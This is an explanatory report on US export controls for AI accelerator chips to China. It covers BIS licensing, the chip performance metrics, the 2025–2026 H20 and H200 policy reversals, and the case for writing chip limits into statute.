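# Writing AI Chip Export Limits into US Law: Performance Thresholds and Mandatory License Denials

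## How AI chip exports are licensed and how chip performance is measured

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required an export license for the most capable AI chips bound for China. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item to a given buyer or country. Commerce set these limits using powers that Congress delegated in 2018, and it can change them. Since late 2025, members of Congress have proposed bills that would take back part of that discretion by writing chip performance limits into statute and ordering the department to refuse licenses for chips above them. As of 4 December 2026, none of these bills had become law. All of them build on the existing licensing system and take most of their technical terms from it.

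### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator is a processor that does very many simple multiplications and additions at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), a primer for the legal site Lawfare, distinguishes between using these chips for training, which develops a model from vast datasets, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce output for users.

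Training and running a large model both take many chips, partly because the model does not fit on one. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the current dispute, holds 141 gigabytes of memory. A model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) needs 350 gigabytes if each parameter takes up two bytes, so storing it takes at least three H200s. Nvidia used eight of them to measure how fast a model of that size runs. Training takes far more chips, because the developer has to divide the work to get through the whole dataset in a reasonable time. When Nvidia (2022) projected the performance of the H100, the H200's predecessor, it assumed 16,000 chips for one GPT-3 workload. Chips that share a job must keep exchanging results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip.

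### From statute to license

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). For goods with both civilian and military uses, it did so through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). ECRA, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, directs the President to control exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. It also directs the Secretary of Commerce, in consultation with State, Defense and Energy, to keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for them. The Secretary may attach conditions to a license, suspend it or revoke it.

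ECRA lists policy aims, some of which conflict, but sets no performance threshold for chips. It directs the government to preserve American military superiority, but also to keep American companies competitive in world markets and to make sparing use of controls that the United States applies alone. Administrations with opposite policies can therefore cite the same statute, and they have. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which tightened the chip rules, quoted ECRA on the need to maintain US technological leadership. Commerce again gave US leadership in AI as the reason when it loosened the rules for the H200 in January 2026.

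The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses AI chip exports. BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations, which include the Commerce Control List, a coded list of controlled items. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by putting the chip in a server first. BIS has also added paragraphs to nine other entries to cover more products that contain these chips.

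Exporters apply to BIS electronically. An application for the upper tier of chips must include a purchase order and state the total computing performance of the goods, according to a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile, a trade-compliance site, updated in August 2026. BIS will generally license no more than the quantity ordered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes how it handles license applications in *Part 750*, in the version current on 1 March 2026. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS checks that the exporter has classified the item correctly. It then approves the application, announces that it intends to deny it, or refers it to other departments. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. A reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must cite a legal basis if it recommends denial. If it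 makes no recommendation in that time, BIS assumes it has no objection.

If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs, and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, but that limit excludes time when the applicant is answering questions or officials are checking on the buyer, so a difficult case can take much longer. An applicant facing refusal gets written reasons and 20 days to respond, and can appeal later. BIS can revoke any license without notice.

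Every stage of this process is inside the executive branch, and the President has the final say. A department that objects to a sale can delay it, but cannot stop it if the President wants it to go ahead. Congress has a role only where a statute gives it one. For example, BIS must notify congressional committees 30 days before licensing certain sensitive items to military, police or intelligence users in countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism. The regulation lists Iran, North Korea and Syria, but not China.

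### Review policies, and who can change them

A license requirement means the exporter must apply for permission, and the review policy determines how likely BIS is to grant it. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses but can approve an application. The Congressional Research Service notes that some lawyers regard this as "effectively barring" exports. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts, without a presumption of denial. Under a mandatory denial, they must refuse every application. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced by three Republicans and three Democrats, would require a license for advanced chips going to foreign adversary countries and order the Secretary to "deny any application for such a license."

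The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue a rule to create or drop a license requirement, or to switch between a presumption of denial and case-by-case review. It can act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts these rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions on supply, customer screening and testing, and took effect on the day it was published. BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when denial is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore works partly by discouraging applications.

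The Bureau of Industry and Security had earlier used the same speed to tighten controls. After the first chip controls in 2022, companies complained that they had no time to prepare. Bureau officials replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. It is hard to design a procedure that lets an agency tighten controls overnight but makes it loosen them slowly, unless Congress writes the difference into law.

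BIS can also send a letter telling a single company that a particular product now needs a license, without publishing a rule. Under the January 2026 rule, chips bound for China must pass through an independent American testing lab, and BIS may disqualify a lab at any time and for any reason by writing to the exporter. Until the exporter finds another lab, its applications are again subject to the presumption of denial.

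BIS cannot bind itself or the next administration. It could write a flat policy of denial into its regulations tomorrow and delete it the following week. Only Congress can require denials that Commerce has no power to lift, and only Congress can then repeal that requirement, though the statute may give Commerce some room to adjust it. ECRA already contains a prohibition of this kind on a smaller matter. It forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a license application, and BIS cannot waive that ban by rule.

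### The four measures

A statute that orders denial has to identify the chips it covers, and the existing regulations supply the yardsticks. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the full definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

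MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the TPP formula doubles MacTOPS, which usually gives the operations-per-second figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. The formula then multiplies by the bit length of the numbers being multiplied, which puts different formats on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several formats, the highest result counts, and the exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip.

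The second measure relates that speed to size:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies with the three-dimensional transistors used in modern manufacturing processes. Limiting density makes it harder to get around a TPP limit by buying a larger number of small, efficient chips that each stay under it.

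The other two measures concern data movement, and BIS defined both for the January 2026 rule. Memory bandwidth, which the rule and the bills call total DRAM bandwidth, is the sum of the data rates between the chip and all its memory chips, in gigabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth is the sum of the data rates in both directions over all the chip's other inputs and outputs, excluding links to chips in the same package. A link to distant memory must count toward one total or the other.

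For example, Nvidia lists the H200's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and, as Nvidia explained when it launched this chip family, doubles the nominal speed. The regulation requires the dense figure, which excludes sparsity and is half as large, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit calculation gives the same result because the chip does half as many operations per second on numbers twice as long. The result for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use, is only 4,288, but the exporter must use the highest value.

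A table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* lists the H200's die area as 814 square millimeters, the same as the H100's. Dividing 15,832 by 814 gives a density of about 19.4. The data sheet lists memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Interconnect bandwidth totals 1,028 gigabytes per second, with 900 from Nvidia's chip-to-chip link and 128 from the standard connection to the rest of the computer.

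The choice between sparse and dense figures can determine whether a chip is eligible for case-by-case review, which the January 2026 rule offers only to chips with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 qualifies at 15,832, but with the sparse figure it would score 31,664 and remain under the presumption of denial. Changing the formula can therefore change which chips are restricted, which is presumably why the SAFE Chips Act ties its definitions of TPP and performance density to the wording of 3A090 on the day before enactment. Later edits to the control list would not change those definitions.

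### The thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created 3A090, which at first covered only chips with both a processing score of 4,800 or more and a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more. The transfer-rate figure comes from *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A manufacturer could therefore sell a chip to China without a license by slowing its links to other chips, while keeping its full computing speed. In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-rate test and set two tiers based on TPP and density. The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density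 from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers fall outside both tiers if their TPP is under 4,800. The H200's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

Neither version of 3A090 included a test of how fast a processor could read its memory. This omission is tolerable for training, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, but it matters more for inference. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially all of the model's parameters from memory.

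When one H200 runs a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each for a single user, it must read all 70 gigabytes from memory to generate each token. At 4,800 gigabytes per second, this takes about 14.6 milliseconds. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per parameter, takes about 0.07 milliseconds, so the processing units, whose speed TPP measures, are idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that one pass through memory yields a token for each of them. A busy data center therefore benefits from a higher TPP, but memory bandwidth still limits the speed of much of the work.

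Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists the same 8-bit speed as the H200's, so the two chips have the same TPP. The H100's memory is smaller and slower, holding 80 gigabytes and running at 3,350 gigabytes per second. Nvidia reports that the H200 runs a 70-billion-parameter model 1.9 times as fast, and TPP cannot account for any of that difference. The 1.9 is Nvidia's own figure, and it reflects the H200's larger memory as well as its faster memory, since Nvidia had the H200 process 32 requests at a time and the H100 only 8.

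Suppose a company builds a chip with the H200's memory and die area but a TPP of only 2,300. Its performance density would be about 2.8, and it would fall outside both tiers of 3A090. For the single user above, the arithmetic would take 0.5 milliseconds instead of 0.07. That is still far less than the 14.6 milliseconds spent reading from memory, so the text would appear at almost the same speed as on the H200. Khawam recounts that Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the thresholds.

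## The H20 and H200 reversals that led to the bills

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, allowed sales of the far more powerful H200, and then restricted renting chips to Chinese firms abroad. None of these changes needed a vote in Congress. The bills respond mainly to the decisions to allow sales and to the payments the government asked for in return.

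### The H20: a license requirement, then a share of revenue

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the H20 to China. The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to the company's regulatory filing (quoted in TipRanks, 2025). It applied to China and every other country in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The H20 had stayed under the published limits on computing speed, so officials restricted it based on memory and interconnect bandwidth, which those limits didn't cover.

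Officials said they worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters report, quotes a group that thought this had already happened. The group said Tencent had put the chips into a site where it trained a large model, which probably violated the existing supercomputer controls. On April 14 the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

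Nvidia first expected the requirement to cost it $5.5 billion. It later recorded a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and TipRanks reports that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

The administration reversed itself in July. By late August Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip* (2025) quotes Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, telling analysts that Washington "has not published a regulation codifying such requirement."

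Kress expected between $2 billion and $5 billion in H20 revenue that quarter if restrictions eased. But Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy the chip, citing security risks, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making it. H20 sales for the quarter came to about $50 million, according to BitcoinMiningStock's summary of the next earnings call, *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. The government's 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

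### The decision to sell the H200

In November 2025 the Commerce Department was considering whether to allow exports of the H200, a better chip than the H20. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes*, citing Reuters, put the H200 at roughly twice the performance of the H20. The gap is wider on TPP alone, since the H200 scores more than three times the threshold that the H20 stayed under.

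On December 8 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra (2026). The announcement followed a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia had also asked to sell chips from the next generation, Blackwell. The administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

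The administration gave economic and strategic reasons for the policy. Trump said it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers," as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for the bureau, argued that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology, while protecting national security," and that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem."

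David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the fullest strategic case for the sales. As Khawam summarizes it, the United States keeps leverage over Chinese AI systems that run on American chips, while a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own and leaves the market to Huawei and Cambricon. This argument would justify the sales even if they raised no money. It depends on the disputed claim that selling chips to China slows Chinese chipmaking, and on China's willingness to buy them.

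### The January 2026 rule, step by step

BIS put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026, with the rule that opened case-by-case review to the H200. To qualify, an exporter has to meet all of the following conditions.

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes easily. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which is less than half of one percent below the limit. BIS names both chips as examples and seems to have set the TPP limit to fit the MI325X. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is well above the limit, with a TPP of about 36,000.

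To qualify for the easier standard, the chip must travel from the United States to an end user in China or Macau. Shipments from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' operations outside China and Macau still face the presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia must bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China under the easier standard.

The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from an American customer, and that production for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

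The cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The Bureau of Industry and Security measures both amounts in total TPP, and counts American shipments from the chip's launch to the date of the application. A controlled chip designed only for China would therefore have an allowance of zero. The allowance for a chip like the H200 can only grow, because new American shipments add to the total and old ones stay in it.

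The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no barred party will use them remotely. It must obtain the buyer's screening procedures, describe the buyer's physical security, and list any intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer models trained on the chips, without BIS authorization, to users not disclosed in the license application.

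An independent American laboratory must check every shipment in the United States before export, but it can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. It confirms the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory may not have a financial stake in the exporter or the buyer.

The laboratory can establish what a chip does, but BIS depends largely on the buyer for information about who will use it, although it says it will routinely check the exporter's certifications. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw "significant verification challenges," according to Khawam. They pointed out that buyers can redirect chips once the chips are in China, and that the most likely buyers have documented links to the Chinese military. The Defense Department lists Tencent,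 for example, as a Chinese military company. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no permissive policy could be enforced, so the United States should prohibit all AI chip exports to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions and told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" them.

### Collecting the 25 percent

The administration collects the 25 percent through a tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. The January export rule does not mention the 25 percent. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule. The tariff applies to eligible chips that enter the United States before going on to China, according to Republic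 World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The export rule ensures that they enter by offering case-by-case review only to chips that pass a test in the United States and ship from there.

A direct charge on exports would have been easier to challenge. ECRA bans license fees, and the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo, not on the exporter's use of the harbor. The 15 percent share of H20 revenue looks like the same kind of charge, since it rises with sales and pays for no service.

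A tariff is formally a tax on imports, so neither prohibition plainly applies to it. A court might not accept that form, however, because chips on this route enter the country only to be exported again, and a challenger could argue that the tariff is an export tax collected on arrival. Section 232 is also an odd fit, since it is meant for imports that threaten national security, and these chips do not stay in the country. Khawam notes that critics have questioned the tariff's legality. A ruling may be hard to get, because the company that pays the tariff would have to challenge the arrangement that lets it sell the chips.

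### How many chips the cap allows

Critics also objected to the volume. Khawam reports that the cap would allow China to acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, but does not show the calculation. If the rule's formula allows exports to reach half of American shipments, that figure implies that American customers had received the equivalent of about 1.8 million H200s. Since each product has its own cap, the estimate presumably converts other eligible chips into H200s according to their performance.

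According to Khawam, 900,000 chips is about twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026, and enough to train models that match or exceed the American frontier models of early 2026. That figure is the limit on what BIS could approve, and sales could be lower because BIS can refuse any application and Beijing can refuse the chips. The limit rises whenever Nvidia or AMD sells more of these chips in the United States.

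### What China bought

After the December announcement, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their H200 orders. By mid-January, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). This was a problem for the strategic case for the sales, which assumed that Chinese companies would come to depend on American hardware. McGuire read the refusals as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic," since Chinese developers were short of computing power and could use any chips they got.

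Both governments then approved some sales. Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing gave conditional approvals and reportedly required companies to also buy Chinese chips. In July 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and rely more on Chinese processors for inference.

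Most of the chips seem not to have reached mainland China. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland in November 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each in the preceding months. The unofficial price suggests that buyers wanted more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier.

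On November 17, 2026, Kress announced that Nvidia was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China." She was interim chief executive at the time because Huang had resigned the week before; he returned to the job after 11 days. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* linked the timing to heightened scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept deliveries even before the halt. The halt was a company decision and left the January rule in place, so Nvidia could apply for new licenses under the same conditions.

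### Reconciling the revenue reports

Reports from late 2026 put Nvidia's revenue from these sales at $2.4 billion, near zero, or zero, because they refer to different periods and some are forecasts. Nvidia earned the $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of its total revenue, from licensed Hopper data center products in China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200 alone, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion* (2026), though some outlets described the $2.4 billion as H200 revenue.

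Around the start of December, The Standard carried a Reuters report that revenue from Chinese data centers was "near zero," but this came from a company statement in August, before the end of the quarter in which Nvidia made $2.4 billion. The zero comes from Nvidia's forecasts, which evidently do not rule out substantial sales. In its August results, Nvidia (2026) told investors that it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China" in the coming quarter, and it then made the $2.4 billion. It made the same assumption in November for the following quarter, although it also said then that shipments had ended.

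Fortune (2025) reported an older, broader figure of $2.8 billion, which covers all Nvidia sales from May to July 2025 to customers with a billing location in China. Billing location is a poor guide to where chips go. Nvidia booked $10.1 billion in sales to Singapore in the same quarter and said the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere."

The $2.4 billion is harder to reconcile with the stockpile in Hong Kong. If that revenue had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, an eight-chip server sold for about $300,000 on the mainland, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys about 64,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $22.5 billion. These estimates are rough because the server price covers other parts and, being unofficial, probably included a premium. Still, 64,000 is close to the total if about six companies had received 10,000 chips each.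 Most likely, the revenue reflects chips that reached mainland customers, and Nvidia had not booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales. Reuters' sources may instead have overstated the stockpile.

If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full sale price, that quarter's sales would have brought the Treasury about $600 million. Meanwhile, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules, with a total list price above $35 billion. These were orders, not deliveries, but they were worth more than fourteen times the quarter's licensed Hopper sales.

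### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers

Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them. In October 2023 BIS barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly say whether the ban covered renting out the chips' computing power. Data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and neighboring countries bought large numbers of advanced chips and served Chinese customers remotely.

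The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), announced on November 15. The rule took effect on November 19, and comments are open until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who sends advanced chips to a foreign data center now needs a license if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in China or another D:5 country. That equals 758 H200s or 334 B200s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the chips among several buildings.

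Data centers that already provided this much had 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. It also required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The new control does not cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips there without triggering it.

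The new control requires a license, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS will review applications case by case. BIS adopted the same standard in January for H200s going to China itself, but the November rule also covers Blackwell chips, whose direct export to China still faces a presumption of denial. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Kress said that demand from other customers was strong enough to prevent any effect on total revenue.

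In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this as a sign that departments had disagreed about issuing the rule, and questioned whether ECRA gives BIS the power to control remote access. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority from Congress. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some remote access arrangements. If a court disagreed and also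 found that ECRA does not cover remote access, BIS could not fix the control by issuing another rule.

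## Deciding whether to fix the limit in law: durability against flexibility

Since the Commerce Department can undo any limit it sets by rule, only a statute can make a chip limit last. The argument for passing one has three premises:

1. A chip limit works better when China, chipmakers and allied governments expect it to last.
2. The executive branch has shown that it will trade the limit away.
3. Congress has the constitutional power to fix the limit in law.

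People who want the executive branch to set the limit argue that chips change faster than laws, that a president needs something to bargain with, that mistakes in a statute are hard to correct, and that a published threshold encourages companies to build chips just below it.

### Expecting the limit to last

Companies and governments spend money now based on guesses about what the rules will be in several years. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bills, says in its briefing summary *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) that controls resting only on executive action can be waived or bargained over. The group argues that a statute would keep Beijing from treating every summit as a chance to unwind the controls.

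Some people who want to sell more chips to China have a similar complaint. ITIF, a technology policy think tank that welcomed the H200 decision, blamed both Biden and Trump in *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) for making chip policy with little support from Congress. It said this left the policy subject to "the whims of each presidency" and gave the industry "no predictable policy to plan against." ITIF proposed a fixed wait of six or 12 months before Chinese companies could order a newly released chip. Congress could write that wait into law too, so durability is a reason to legislate but not a reason to choose a strict limit over a loose one.

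Allied governments matter because Washington wants the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China. In *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security write that these governments get conflicting messages from Congress and a White House that seems open to business with China. They argue that the confusion has "made it seem like export controls are negotiable." Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the same swings in US policy as a problem for industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, though it doubts that chips will remain a bottleneck for Chinese AI.

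China is the harder case because a ban that everyone expects to last gives Chinese companies more reason to invest in domestic chips, while a ban that might end soon gives some of them a reason to wait for Nvidia's chips. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, an industry group, points out that Chinese officials and executives have openly said that American restrictions sped up their efforts. Supporters of the bills usually reply that Beijing's drive for self-reliance is older than the controls. That is true, but the controls could still have sped it up.

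A better reply is that the reversals have already given China a reason not to depend on American chips. A Chinese company that lost access to the H20 in April 2025 and regained it in July had learned not to rely on it. Khawam reports that in January 2026, when the H200 was newly available, Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better." If that is how Beijing sees American chips, a looser limit would not make China much more dependent on them. A lasting ban would still guarantee Huawei customers, so this premise is stronger for chipmakers and allies than for China.

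In the Washington Examiner's *Say no to veto* (2026), Mario Ottero of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, counters that a congressional role in licensing would itself add "political volatility" and make the United States look like an unreliable supplier. His objection has some force against the part of the AI OVERWATCH Act that would let Congress review individual licenses, but much less against a flat denial, which leaves no case-by-case decisions to make.

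### Whether the executive will trade it away

On June 12, 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the bureau imposes controls for national security and foreign policy reasons, not to gain leverage in trade talks. About a month later, the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Reuters, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," referring to rare earth magnets that American manufacturers needed from China (Malay Mail, 2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in June had denied to Congress that the deal was a quid pro quo, said the H20 control "was a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

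Two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, set these statements side by side in a letter to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). They also warned that allies might doubt American sincerity the next time Washington asked them to adopt controls of their own. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that governments had never before treated export controls as bargaining chips and had instead adjusted them when threats, technology or an adversary's behavior changed.

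Besides the H20, another case arose in 2025, when Commerce tried to extend its blacklist automatically to any company at least half owned by a listed firm. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate, as David Feith of the Hudson Institute told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

Lutnick and Bessent may have exaggerated the role of magnets. The New York Times, which the two Democrats cite, reported that Trump decided to lift the H20 restriction by the end of an hour-long meeting with Jensen Huang, which suggests that lobbying mattered more. Bessent also said that Huawei already had an equivalent chip. That would be an ordinary technical reason to relax a control, but it would not explain why the administration had imposed it three months earlier. The case for legislating is much the same whether Beijing or Nvidia persuaded the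 president to lift the limit, but it would be weaker if he had a good technical reason, because officials should be able to act on one.

A more serious objection is that the administration allowed China to buy the H20 and H200 but kept the best chips from it. Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwells, and the November 2026 rule tightened access to them overseas. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes White House spokesman Kush Desai claiming "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history."

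But the limit on the H200 had also looked firm. On December 4, 2025, six senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would put the administration's "current limits" into law, according to *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025). Four days later, Trump announced the H200 sales. This is evidence that the administration will trade away a limit it has recently defended. Nothing in the law prevents it from doing the same with Blackwells, but the H200 decision doesn't show that it would.

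O'Bagy argues that BIS already has the authority it needs and lacks only money, staff and better enforcement tools. More staff would help BIS catch smugglers, but it would not stop a president from approving the sales.

### Whether Congress has the power

Newsmax reported that David Sacks endorsed a post that criticized the AI OVERWATCH Act as an attempt to limit Trump's authority over chip exports. The bill would limit that authority, and the constitutional question is whether the president held it in his own right.

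Congress delegated its Article I power over exports by statute, so it can narrow that delegation. Khawam counts four comprehensive statutes on dual-use exports since 1949.

To resist a ban, a president would have to rely on Article II, which makes the president commander in chief and gives the office its role in diplomacy. *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), which defenders of broad presidential power often cite, does not establish that a president may permit exports that Congress has forbidden. The Supreme Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations, but it was upholding an arms embargo that Congress had authorized.

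The usual framework for that situation comes from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the expressed will of Congress. The president then wins only if the Constitution gives the president alone the power in question. The president won on that ground in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), which concerned the power to recognize foreign governments. The same argument would be hard to make about exports because the Constitution assigns foreign commerce to Congress.

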